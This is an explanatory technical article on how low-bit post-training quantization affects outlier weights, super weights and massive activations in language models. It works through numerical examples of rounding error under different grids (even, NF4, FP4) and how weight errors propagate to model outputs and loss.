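# How low-bit quantization affects outlier weights in language models, and whether those weights store specific knowledge

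## Weights, low-bit storage and what counts as an outlier

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It stores what it learned in training as numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers usually publish each weight in a 16-bit format. In that format, the 80 billion weights of Qwen-3-Coder-Next take up 159.4 gigabytes (Rose, 2026, *Quantization from the ground up*). Post-training quantization shrinks a model by replacing each weight with one of a few permitted values, without further training. Four bits allow sixteen values and reduce the same 80 billion weights to roughly 40 gigabytes. The model also runs faster, because most of the time needed to generate a single answer goes to fetching weights from memory (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2023, *SqueezeLLM*).

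Rounding a language model's billions of weights to sixteen values does some damage. A common explanation is that quantization damages the outliers most, the few weights far larger than the rest. According to *QWHA* (2025), for example, a paper on fine-tuning quantized models, the quantizer often cuts large outliers down to the end of its range, which leaves large errors, and the model's accuracy is highly sensitive to those weights. One could easily infer that the large weights hold particular facts or skills, which low-bit storage then erases.

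Each part of this could be true without the others. A large weight may have a large rounding error itself, or it may stretch the grid it shares with other weights and increase their rounding errors. An error in a weight may or may not change the model's output. A weight can also be essential to the model without storing any fact.

### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a vector for each token. The vector is a list of numbers (2,048 of them in OLMo-1B, a small open model). A stack of layers revises these vectors, and each layer adds something to the vector and passes the sum on. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) writes this as h<sub>ℓ</sub> = h<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + F<sub>ℓ</sub>(h<sub>ℓ−1</sub>), where F<sub>ℓ</sub>(h<sub>ℓ−1</sub>)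 is what layer ℓ adds. The running sum is called the residual stream, a position in the vector is a channel, and a single number in the stream is an activation. Weights stay fixed after training, whereas the model computes new activations for every text.

The weights sit in matrices. A weight matrix turns one vector into another, each output number being a weighted sum of all the input numbers, so that the weight in row *r* and column *c* sets how strongly input *c* pushes output *r*. Every layer has two blocks of such matrices. Self-attention moves information between tokens, and its query and key matrices determine which tokens attend to which. The feed-forward layer then works on each token separately. In recent models it has the form

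FFN(x) = B((Ax) ⊙ σ(Gx)),

where A is the up-projection, G the gate, B the down-projection, σ a simple nonlinear function, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. A and G expand the vector into a longer hidden one, and B brings it back to the width of the residual stream. In OLMo-1B the down-projection has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, close to 17 million weights. A large weight at row *r* and column *c* of that matrix amplifies hidden number *c* into channel *r* of the residual stream, as Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, explain, and the running sum carries the result to later layers.

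How could a fact sit in such a matrix? Researchers who study the internals of models place factual recall mainly in the feed-forward layers. The account in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) is that the fixed weights there connect features to other features, so that once the model has combined "Michael" with "Jordan", the layer can add what goes with that name. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, make the idea exact. Let a key vector **k** stand for a question ("the capital of France") and a value vector **v** for its answer. The layer stores the fact if its output for **k** has a larger inner product with the right **v** than with any other value vector. The simplest device that does this is a matrix

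W = Σ<sub>j</sub> **v**<sub>j</sub> **k**<sub>j</sub><sup>⊤</sup>,

with one term per fact. Each term is itself a full matrix, whose entry at row *r* and column *c* is the product of **v**'s *r*-th number and **k**'s *c*-th. Every fact therefore writes to the whole of W, and every weight is a sum of small contributions from all the facts.

Garcia and colleagues prove that a gated feed-forward layer is mathematically equivalent to a memory of this kind after a suitable rescaling of its hidden features. They also build layers of N weights that store a number of facts proportional to N/log N, the best possible rate. Older accounts assign each fact to an individual neuron (one hidden number and its attached weights), which uses the weights less efficiently. If facts are instead distributed across the weights, changing one weight shifts many answers slightly, and an answer flips only if the shift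 exceeds its margin, the right value's lead over its nearest rival. The proof shows that a layer can store facts this way, but whether training produces such layers is an empirical question.

### Bits, shared scales and how to measure the damage

Most quantizers place their permitted values on an evenly spaced grid, and the distance between neighbouring values is the step size. Storing a separate grid for each weight would cancel the storage savings, so a group of weights, often 64 or 128, shares one. The largest weight in the group normally sets the grid's range. At 4 bits, a single outlier therefore stretches the sixteen available values over a wider range, and the quantizer rounds the other weights more coarsely. Some quantizers avoid this by clipping the outlier, which means reducing it to a chosen limit.

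Each group's shared scale also takes up space. A 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds an eighth of a bit per weight, so a "four-bit" model may use 4.125 bits per weight. With groups of 16, the overhead would be a full bit. *SpQR* (Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues, 2023) uses groups of 8 to 32 weights and reduces this overhead by quantizing the scales as well. Some methods also round the activations, but many leave them in 16 bits and compress only the stored weights.

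The usual measure of quantization damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token of a test text. Lower perplexity is better. LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, has a perplexity of 5.47 on the WikiText collection, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. Because perplexity averages over all tokens, including commas and articles, a model could lose many rare facts with little change in its perplexity. Closed-book question answering tests factual knowledge more directly, because the model must answer from its weights alone.

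In an ablation, the experimenter sets a weight or an activation to zero, or to its average value, and sees what changes. If the model fails, it depended on that number, but the experimenter can't tell from the failure what the number stored, or whether it stored anything in particular.

### Four things that share a name

Researchers use "outlier" for at least four different things, and findings about one of them tend to travel under the name of another.

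In the simplest sense, an outlier weight is one whose magnitude is far above that of most weights in its matrix or group. The choice of threshold is largely subjective. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 1,000 times the mean magnitude of the weight's row. In LLaMA2-7B, the paper finds these extreme weights mainly in the down-projections of the second layer and the last two. Kim and colleagues use a percentile instead, which guarantees a fixed share of outliers however the weights are distributed. *A Hardware-Aware, Per-Layer Methodology for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a much milder threshold, extracting any weight beyond about 2.7 standard deviations in its block of 16, or roughly 0.3% of all weights. The threshold is chosen so that 92% of blocks of 16 Gaussian values would contain no outliers, which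 means that 8% would contain at least one even if training had done nothing unusual.

A weight is sensitive if a small change to it greatly raises the model's loss (the error score that training minimises). Kim and colleagues estimate sensitivity from squared gradients, which measure how steeply the loss responds to each weight, and multiply it by the squared rounding error to predict the damage from rounding. A weight's size affects this prediction only through the rounding error, so a small weight can rank high. The word "outlier" can mislead here, because Dettmers and colleagues use it for weights whose rounding badly disturbs the layer's output, even after the other weights in the layer have adjusted to compensate. They report that, in some cases, 1% of the weights cause more than three quarters of a matrix's rounding error. They did not select these weights by size, so the result does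 not show that the largest weights cause most of the error.

Super weights are much rarer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* for single weights whose removal stops a model from writing coherent text. They find these weights by running one prompt through the model and looking for a spike in the inputs and outputs of a down-projection. The spike's position in the input gives the weight's column, and its position in the output gives the row. Llama-7B has one super weight, at row 3968 and column 7003, which is not the model's largest weight. No model in their directory has more than six.

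A search by size can miss super weights. Subramanian and colleagues set the two largest down-projection weights to zero in each of five models outside that directory and saw no measurable effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, which does collapse without its two super weights. The five models may still have super weights elsewhere, since the experimenters ranked weights by magnitude and did not look for spikes.

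The fourth kind of outlier is an activation rather than a weight. Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2, and a short sentence produces at most four among about 40,000 activations. They always occur in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Their values barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

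*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes massive activations from channel-wise outliers, where a whole channel has high values across many tokens. Sun and colleagues counted 10 such channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them carried massive activations. Both types of outlier make activations hard to round. Neither is part of the stored file, so a method that compresses only weights never rounds them, but it still has to account for them because they multiply the weights.

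The four sometimes coincide. Yu and colleagues list LLaMA2-7B's super weight in row 2533, one of the two channels where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations, and for LLaMA2-13B both groups report 4743. When a large activation is multiplied by a large weight, the product far exceeds every other term in the sum. An and colleagues found that the channels of down-projection weight outliers matched those of activation outliers in every case they checked. This overlap probably explains much of the confusion over terms, but it involves only a handful of weights among billions, and most weights that a quantizer would label outliers have no such role.

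### What trained weights look like

A bell curve thins out quickly, so among 14 million values drawn from one, the largest magnitude would be only about twice the 99th percentile. That ratio is a baseline for judging how unusual the large weights are.

*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) measures the middle and the far end of the distribution of weight magnitudes separately. For the middle, it drops the smallest and largest tenth of the magnitudes in each matrix and fits a Weibull curve to the rest. On that curve, the share of weights with magnitude above *x* is exp(−(*x*/λ)<sup>*k*</sup>), where λ sets the overall size and *k* the shape. For Gaussian weights, the same procedure gives a *k* of about 1.20. Across twelve models from seven families, with 70 million to 14 billion weights, the median *k* of the feed-forward matrices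 is between 1.186 and 1.204. Developers initialize these matrices with Gaussian random numbers, and the bulk of the weights keeps nearly that shape even though training changes the matrices a great deal. Query and key matrices are further from the Gaussian value, with a median *k* between 0.76 and 0.99 in two OLMo models and between 1.10 and 1.16 in five others.

The trimming removes the very weights at issue, so *k* cannot detect an outlier. For the far end Ding compares the largest weight with the 99th percentile. In Pythia-70m, a small model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, the pooled feed-forward and attention-output weights show nothing unusual at step 1. By step 5,000 the largest weight is 9.8 times the 99th percentile. At the end, step 143,000, the ratio is 14.3. Isolated large weights turn up in all eight models that Ding examined in this way, with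 the ratio computed for each layer:

| Model | Typical layer | Most extreme layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 7.2 | 15.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 6.6 | 13.4 |
| Pythia-410m | 8.0 | 19.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 11.3 | 21.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8.6 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-1-7B | 27.7 | 107.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.3 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3 | 40.4 |

Other measurements also show most weights clustered together and a few far outside the cluster. In the attention matrices of LLaMA-1 7B, *Minimizing the Hidden Cost of Scales* (2026) reports a bulk close to Gaussian, a small number of very large weights, and sharp deviations in the first layer. Kim and colleagues plotted attention-output and down-projection weights from LLaMA-7B and found nearly all of them within about a tenth of the full range, though they give the share as 99.9% in one place and 99% in another. The 99% figure corresponds to a ratio of ten in Ding's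 terms.

Ding calls the isolated weights "super-weights" based on their size alone. The method reads the stored weights without running the model, so it cannot detect the activation spikes that Yu and colleagues use to identify super weights. Ding also did not remove the weights to test the effect. Some of them may well be super weights in the original sense, but the null result from five models is a reason not to assume so.

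An earlier study, *Learning from Students* (Dotzel, Chen and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict the near-Gaussian finding. It profiled 30 neural networks and concluded that Student's t-distribution describes most of them better than a Gaussian does. The t-distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Both become more pronounced as ν, the degrees of freedom, gets smaller, and when ν is above roughly 10 the curve is hard to tell from a Gaussian. The average ν for weights was 6.78 in LLaMA2-7B, 1.66 in Mistral-7B and 10.13 in BLOOM-7B, where the Gaussian fitted slightly better.

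The two studies use "heavy-tailed" differently. Dotzel and colleagues fit a distribution to the whole tensor and claim that large weights are more common than in a Gaussian, becoming gradually rarer as size increases. Ding describes feed-forward matrices whose weights are nearly Gaussian except for a few that are clearly separated from the rest. A designer of number formats would handle gradual tails by changing the spacing of the sixteen values, as Dotzel and colleagues propose, but would handle a few separate weights by treating only those weights differently.

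Trimming does not fully reconcile the studies, which both include Mistral-7B. In a t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, the 90th percentile of magnitude is 3.6 times the median, compared with 2.4 times in a Gaussian, and Ding keeps the part of the distribution where they differ. Pooling may explain some of the difference, because a mixture of bell curves of different widths has heavier tails than any one of them. In Ding's data, matrices that each gave a *k* of 1.205 at the start of training gave 1.153 when merged.

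In one training run, the damage from four-bit storage rose sharply while the tails of the weight distribution were getting lighter, although heavier tails might be expected to do more damage. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) measures the tails by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and depends mostly on the extreme weights because it averages fourth powers. Over 16 checkpoints, excess kurtosis rose from 1.2 to 27.9 during the first two phases of training, then fell in the third, when the damage from four-bit rounding increased. The correlation between kurtosis and damage within the third phase is weak (−0.26) and rests on few checkpoints, so it is little evidence that lighter tails do harm. But the fall in kurtosis does count against a build-up of outliers as the cause of the increased damage.

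## How rounding error is shared between outlier weights and ordinary weights

Whether rounding error falls mostly on outlier weights or on ordinary weights depends on how the quantizer chooses the range of its grid. Some quantizers clip large outliers and leave them with large errors, as *QWHA* describes. Others store the outliers almost exactly but round the ordinary weights around them so coarsely that their values are lost.

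### From a weight to a four-bit code and back

The simplest quantizer, round-to-nearest, treats each weight *w* in a group as follows:

q = clamp(round(*w* / s), −Q, Q),  ŵ = s · q.

Here s is the step size and Q the largest code. Dividing by s expresses the weight as a number of steps, and rounding picks the nearest whole number. The clamp replaces anything beyond ±Q with ±Q. Multiplying by s then restores the original units and gives ŵ, the value the quantized model uses. The file holds only the codes q and one s for each group. Four bits could encode the sixteen integers from −8 to 7, but *INT v.s. FP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of integer and floating-point formats, drops −8 to keep the grid symmetric, which leaves fifteen levels from −7 to 7.

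If the largest weight sets the range, the scale is s = max|*w*| / Q. That weight then maps to Q or −Q, and the clamp changes no weights. A quantizer that clips uses a smaller s, so the largest weights fall outside the grid.

A common variant shifts the grid to run from the group's lowest weight to its highest. *FlashQuant* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the grid's step as s = (*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w*<sub>min</sub>) / (2<sup>b</sup> − 1) for b bits, and adds a whole number called the zero-point to every code. The shift helps when a group's weights extend much further on one side of zero than the other.

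A weight inside the range can be off by at most half a step. Outside it the error has no limit, as Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey, points out. The typical error inside the range follows from one assumption: the steps are so small that weights lie evenly across each rounding interval. The error e is then equally likely to take any value between −s/2 and s/2, and its mean square is

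(1/s) ∫ e² de = s²/12,

with the integral running from −s/2 to s/2. Halving the step therefore quarters the squared error. Jokar cautions that the formula is exact only as the step shrinks to nothing and "merely good at four bits". In a group with one extreme outlier it can be far off.

### One outlier among 127 ordinary weights

In an example group of 128 weights, 127 have a standard deviation of 0.02 and magnitudes of at most 0.056, and the remaining weight is 0.8.

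If the largest weight sets the range, the step is 0.8/7, or 0.114. The outlier gets code 7 and comes back as 0.8. Every weight smaller than half a step, 0.057, rounds to zero, including the other 127, so their summed squared error is 127 × 0.02², about 0.051. The s²/12 formula overestimates this error at 0.138 because it assumes weights are spread over the whole rounding interval, while these all sit near the middle of one.

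Rounding sets 127 of the group's 128 weights to zero, yet the error of 0.051 is only about 7% of the group's total sum of squares, 0.69. The percentage is small because the outlier alone contributes 0.64 of that total.

The outlier comes back exactly only if the format stores the step precisely. *MixFP4* (2026) treats the error of a block's largest weight as negligible for formats with a high-precision scale. Some formats allow only power-of-two steps, so the step of 0.114 becomes 0.125 and the outlier comes back as 0.75. Rounding the step down to 0.0625 would clip the outlier at 0.44. Chen and colleagues round such steps up to avoid this clipping error.

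If the quantizer clips at 0.056, the step shrinks to 0.008, and the ordinary weights together contribute only 127 × 0.008²/12, or about 0.0007, to the squared error. Clipping reduces the outlier to 0.056, an error of 0.744, which is 0.55 when squared. The outlier therefore accounts for 99.9% of the total squared error, which is eleven times as large as without clipping.

Choosing a clipping limit between these two does not reduce the total squared error in this group. With a limit above 0.78, all the ordinary weights still round to zero. A somewhat lower limit keeps a few of the largest ones from rounding to zero, but it increases the outlier's error by more than it reduces theirs. Below 0.57, the outlier's squared error alone exceeds the whole group's error without clipping, which is 0.051. A quantizer that minimizes total squared error would therefore not clip this group, and would round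 all 127 ordinary weights to zero.

Clipping can reduce the total error when the outlier is milder, but it can also make the outlier's own error much larger. If the 0.8 weight were instead 0.1, or five standard deviations, clipping at 0.082 would lower the group's total error from about 0.0022 to about 0.0018. The clipped weight would then account for almost a fifth of that total.

Clipping outliers to reduce the overall error can harm the model. *EasyQuant* (2024) reports that optimizing the quantization range directly made performance drop severely, and attributes the drop to the clipped outliers. When the method first excluded the outliers from quantization, performance improved as the error fell. Two groups of weights with the same squared error can evidently affect the model's output very differently, depending on which weights the error falls on.

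The quantizer can also set the outlier aside, storing 0.8 separately in 16 bits, putting a zero in its place and fitting the grid to the other 127 weights. The step is 0.008, as with clipping, but the outlier's error is negligible, so the total error is about 0.0007, 75 times less than when the outlier sets the range. Lin and colleagues report a benefit in a whole model, where keeping 1% of LLaMA3-8B's weights in high precision lowered its four-bit perplexity from 6.896 to 5.979.

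### Grids with uneven spacing

A designer can space the sixteen values unevenly, with more near zero and fewer at the ends, because most weights are small. The best-known such grid is NF4, or 4-bit NormalFloat, which places its values according to the quantiles of a bell curve. A quantizer divides the weights in each block by the block's largest magnitude, so that they all lie between −1 and 1, and then rounds each one to the nearest NF4 value.

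*QLoRA* (2023), the paper that introduced NF4, lists all sixteen of its values. They are spaced farther apart away from zero, so larger weights are rounded more coarsely. Rounded to three places, zero and the positive values are 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723 and 1. The gaps between them grow from 0.080 next to zero to 0.277 at the end. On the negative side, the gaps grow from 0.091 to 0.304.

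NF4 scales each block of weights by the magnitude of its largest weight. Because the NF4 grid includes −1 and 1, that weight always matches a grid value. *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (Blumenberg, Graave and Fingscheidt, 2025) explains that NF4 therefore keeps it in full 16-bit precision. The other large weights in the block are the most exposed to rounding error.

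In the example group, the NF4 values on either side of zero correspond to 0.064 and −0.073. Roughly nine in ten of the ordinary weights still round to zero, and the rest round to one of those two values. The total error is about 0.04, compared with 0.051 on the even grid. But if the group also held a weight of 0.69, it would fall halfway between 0.58 and 0.8 and have an error of 0.11 whichever way it was rounded. On the even grid, no unclipped weight can be off by more than 0.057.

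Some evidence suggests that models need the exact endpoints, −1 and 1. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, found that forcing a grid to include −1, 0 and 1 raises the average error but is essential for the quantized model's performance. Yoshida suggests that large values matter even though they are rarer. Blumenberg and colleagues also report worse perplexity without the three values, but they find that leaving them out worsens the average error too. Both comparisons are weak evidence about large weights, because the three values include zero and far more weights lie near zero than at the endpoints.

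Recent NVIDIA chips support another uneven grid, FP4, in hardware. Its magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The grid has nothing between 4 and 6, so if a block's largest weight maps to 6, the format cannot represent values between two thirds of that maximum and the maximum. *Four Over Six* (Cook, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a block of 10, 20, 30 and 40. If 40 maps to 6, the format rounds the scale to 6.5. Dividing 30 by that scale gives 4.62, which rounds to 4 and converts back to 26, an error of 13%. If 40 maps to 4 instead, the scale is 10 and all four numbers come back exactly.

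Cook and colleagues then tested which rounding errors hurt Llama-3.1-8B the most, using blocks of 16. Keeping the scales in high precision barely helped when the values were still rounded to FP4, but the model recovered completely when only the scales were rounded. Next they rounded only some of the values, chosen by scaled magnitude. Perplexity rose slowly until values above 4 were rounded too, and then rose steeply. Rounding values around 5, in the middle of the widest gap between FP4 values, did the most harm. The experiment rounded activations as well as weights, so it does not establish how much of the harm came from the weights.

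Mapping every block's maximum to 4 gives up part of the range needed to represent small values. For the one-billion-weight Llama 3 model, it raised word-level perplexity from 14.27 to 14.75. Cook and colleagues therefore try both mappings on each block and keep the one with the smaller squared error, which lowers perplexity to 13.84, compared with 11.98 for the unquantized model.

### Crest factor, group size and bits

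The rounding error an outlier adds to its group depends on how much larger its magnitude is than the others. The crest factor κ measures this as the group's largest magnitude divided by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared weight). It ranges from 1, when all magnitudes are equal, to the square root of the group size, when only one weight is nonzero. For 128 weights, the maximum is 11.3. The example group has a crest factor of 10.9, or 2.8 without its outlier.

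Putting s = max|*w*| / Q into s²/12 and dividing by the mean squared weight gives the error relative to the group's own size:

relative squared error ≈ κ² / (12 Q²).

*MixFP4* derives this formula and then multiplies it by (g − 1)/g for a block of g weights, because one weight in the block has almost no error. Doubling the crest factor quadruples the relative error. A fifth bit raises Q from 7 to 15 and divides the error by a little more than four, so an extra bit roughly offsets a doubling of the crest factor.

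At eight bits, Q is 127. A group with a crest factor of 8 has a relative error of about 11% at four bits and 0.03% at eight. Jokar uses the same relation to explain why eight bits are comfortably enough for storage while four are not. In the example group, an eight-bit grid that extends to 0.8 has a step of 0.0063, which is smaller than the step of the four-bit grid clipped at 0.056, and the total error is about 0.0004.

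Smaller groups help for a different reason, because an outlier then shares its grid with fewer weights. If the example is split into eight groups of 16, the 15 weights grouped with the outlier still round to zero, but the other 112 now have steps of at most 0.008. The total error falls from 0.051 to below 0.007. The crest factor of the group containing the outlier also falls, from 10.9 to 4.0, but only because 4.0 is the maximum for a group of 16. The rounding error of the ordinary weights in that group is exactly the same as before.

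The arithmetic for the different ways of storing the example group is as follows, at four bits except in the last row:

| Storage | Step near zero | Squared error of the outlier | Summed squared error of the 127 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight sets the range | 0.114 | 0 | 0.051 |
| Grid shifted to run from −0.056 to 0.8 | 0.057 | almost 0 | 0.03 |
| NF4 | 0.064 and 0.073 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Eight groups of 16 | 0.114 in one group, at most 0.008 in the others | 0 | below 0.007 |
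| Clipping at 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.55 | 0.0007 |
| Outlier stored separately | 0.008 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| Eight bits, largest weight sets the range | 0.006 | 0 | 0.0004 |

Larger blocks lose precision even when they contain no outlier weights. Blumenberg and colleagues simulated purely Gaussian weights and found that the error of every block-wise quantizer they tested grew with block size. This happens because the largest value in a block sets the rounding grid for the rest, and that value tends to be larger in a bigger block.

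Chen and colleagues measured crest factors in Llama-3.1-8B. When a whole channel shared one scale, the median was 6.2 and the highest value was 60. The median fell to 2.48 with blocks of 32 and to 2.16 with blocks of 16. A random rotation, which mixes the values in a block until they look nearly Gaussian, lowered these medians only to 2.35 and 2.10. Outliers therefore cause little trouble in a typical small block. However, the figures pool weights with activations and gradients, and each is an average over all the blocks of a matrix, so one ruined block among many thousands would not show up.

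The crest factor also affects which grid works best. For blocks of 16 weights, Chen and colleagues calculate that an evenly spaced four-bit grid is more accurate than FP4 when the crest factor is below 2.39 and less accurate above it. When a block contains a large outlier, its ordinary weights fall close to zero on the grid, so FP4's finer spacing there reduces error more than its coarser spacing near the maximum increases it.

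### Where measured error concentrates

The example has one outlier, but real weight matrices contain many large weights of various sizes. *ICQuant* (Li, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) counts the largest 5% of weights in each row as outliers. In Llama2-7B, these weights take up about half of the range of values. Halving the range shrinks the quantization step as much as adding a bit would, so *ICQuant* concludes that the quantizer effectively uses one bit of capacity on 5% of the weights.

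The figure does not mean that training produced anything unusual. Among 4,096 Gaussian values, a typical row length in this model, the most extreme lie about 3.5 standard deviations from zero. The 5% farthest from zero start at 1.96 standard deviations, so they would take up about 45% of the range. Most of the inefficiency that Li and colleagues describe would therefore occur with any bell curve, and a few extreme weights add to it.

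Li and colleagues also tested whether outliers are randomly positioned within each row. In most matrices, their positions were statistically indistinguishable from random, but in attention-output matrices, 62% of rows failed the test in Llama2-7B and 95% in Llama3-8B. Random positions limit the benefit of quantizing weights in small groups, because if 5% of weights are outliers, 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one. When Li and colleagues gave the outliers and the other weights separate grids, which halves the range of each, the squared error fell to about a quarter at roughly 3.3 bits per weight, as the s²/12 formula predicts.

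*QWHA* plots the errors of a single matrix, the key projection in layer 14 of a four-bit LLaMA-3.2-3B. Most errors lie within half a step of zero, and the very large ones come from outliers beyond the clamp limit. This is the clipped case of the worked example, which can arise only where the grid stops well short of the largest weight.

A second plot in the same paper shows that output channels (the rows of the matrix) with larger weights also have larger errors. *QWHA* connects this to outliers, but a shared scale would produce the same pattern without any. If every weight in a row were ten times larger, the quantization step and all the rounding errors would be too, and relative precision would stay the same. The plot therefore doesn't show whether a row has one extreme weight or all its weights are large.

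The same difficulty affects the measurements in *Quantization of Large Models with Weight Outliers and Sparsity* (Tsigkounakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Tsigkounakis and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B to NF4 in blocks of 64 and summed the squared errors of each row. A small subset of rows had far more error than the rest, particularly in the feed-forward layers. The paper describes both single large weights and entire rows of weights that are much larger than those elsewhere. These differences between rows are consistent with the random positions that Li and colleagues found, because Li and colleagues compared positions within a row, not different rows.

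NF4 does not clip, and it preserves the largest weight in each block, so the excess error in those rows must come from the other weights, up to 63 per block. Some of these may be large weights that fall in the wide gaps between NF4's outer levels, while others may be ordinary weights rounded on a grid stretched by the block's largest weight. Summing the error over a row does not separate the two.

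A row's error is also a poor guide to how much the row matters. Tsigkounakis and colleagues first corrected the quantized model with a small additional matrix, which brought its word-level perplexity to 7.93. They then stored in high precision the 1% of rows with the most remaining error. This lowered perplexity only to 7.89, closing about a tenth of the gap to the original model's 7.55. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same step made perplexity slightly worse, raising it from 9.83 to 9.86.

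### Whether outliers have the largest errors

The claim that quantization damages outliers most is literally true of quantizers that clip. Li and colleagues name two, BitDistiller and OmniQuant, which tune the clipping limit, and argue that the resulting errors on outliers make the technique less useful. The claim is also partly true of NF4 and FP4, where a large weight can have a large error unless it is the largest in its block.

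On an even grid that stretches to the largest weight, which Jokar describes as the default in deployed systems, the outlier has the smallest rounding error in its group, but it still causes most of the group's error. In the worked example, removing it from the grid eliminates almost 99% of the squared error, nearly all of which was in the other weights. Papers that call outliers the main source of quantization error may mean either that outliers have the largest errors themselves or that they cause most of the error in other weights.

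Jokar explains the default by saying that outliers carry signal the output depends on, so developers prefer to represent them. In the supporting experiment, setting outlier feature dimensions to zero did far more harm than zeroing the same number of random dimensions. Those dimensions are activation channels, so the result is at best indirect evidence about large weights.

Whether four-bit storage erases any knowledge held in the largest weights depends on how the quantizer sets its range. If a fact depended on the 0.8 weight in the example and on no other weight in its group, a quantizer without clipping would preserve that fact and erase whatever the other 127 weights contributed.

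## Which weight errors change what the model outputs

The effect of a rounding error depends on the input that the model multiplies the weight by. The same error can therefore be harmless in one column of a matrix and very damaging in another, so the stored weights alone are not enough to predict its effect.

### From weight error to output error

Let **w** be one row of a weight matrix and **ŵ** the same row after quantization, so that the error is **e** = **ŵ** − **w**. For an input vector **x**, the row's output shifts by

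**e**<sup>⊤</sup>**x** = Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sub>j</sub> x<sub>j</sub>.

Squaring this shift and averaging it over many inputs gives the expected squared error of the output:

E[(**e**<sup>⊤</sup>**x**)²] = **e**<sup>⊤</sup>H**e**, where H = E[**x** **x**<sup>⊤</sup>].

H has one row and one column for every input channel. The diagonal entry H<sub>jj</sub> is the mean square of input *j*, and the entry H<sub>jk</sub> is the average product of inputs *j* and *k*. Written out, the expected error is

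Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sub>j</sub>² H<sub>jj</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠k</sub> e<sub>j</sub> e<sub>k</sub> H<sub>jk</sub>.

The first sum multiplies each squared weight error by the mean square of its input. The second sum covers interactions between pairs of errors, which can cancel or reinforce each other when their inputs rise and fall together. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *OWQ* that all rows of a matrix share one H because they receive the same inputs. Papers on quantization usually write H as 2XX<sup>⊤</sup>, with one column of X per token, which differs from the H used here only by a constant factor.

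In the 128-weight example, suppose that the inputs are independent, average to zero and have a mean square of 1. The output error then equals the summed squared weight error: 0.051 if the grid stretches to the outlier of 0.8, and 0.55 if the quantizer clips the outlier at 0.056. If only the outlier's input changes in size, the expected squared output error becomes:

| Typical size of the outlier's input | Grid stretched to the outlier | Outlier clipped at 0.056 |
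|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 1,384 |

When the outlier's input is 0.01, clipping changes its contribution by less than 0.01 and makes the group as a whole about 70 times more accurate. When the input is 50, the same clipping shifts the output by about 37, while the other 127 weights together typically contribute about 0.2. The two methods are equally accurate at an input of about 0.3.

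An error in an ordinary weight can also matter, because it is multiplied by the weight's input. If a weight of 0.02 has an input of 50 and the stretched grid rounds the weight to zero, the output shifts by 1. The squared error is then about twenty times that from the rest of the group.

When an outlier stretches the quantization grid, the harm depends on the inputs to its neighbouring weights, not on its own input. Rounding errors in those neighbours can together shift the output by at most half a grid step times the sum of their input magnitudes. If those inputs are near zero, stretching the grid can leave the output almost unchanged. *Astro* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on a layer's error in which the size of the weight outliers is multiplied by the size of the activations.

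### From output error to the model's loss

Later layers may amplify a shift in one layer's output or barely respond to it. The usual way to estimate the effect on the model's loss L is a second-order expansion:

L(**ŵ**) − L(**w**) ≈ **g**<sup>⊤</sup>**e** + ½ **e**<sup>⊤</sup>C**e**.

Here **w** stands for all the model's weights, **g** is the gradient of the loss, and C is its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. A model with billions of weights has far too many pairs of weights for anyone to compute C in full. Kim and colleagues simplify the expansion in three steps. They assume that training has brought the gradient close to zero, which removes the first term. They replace C with the Fisher information matrix, the average of **gg**<sup>⊤</sup> over a set of sample texts. Finally, they keep only its diagonal:

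L(**ŵ**) − L(**w**) ≈ ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> F<sub>ii</sub> e<sub>i</sub>²,

where F<sub>ii</sub> is the average squared gradient of weight *i*.

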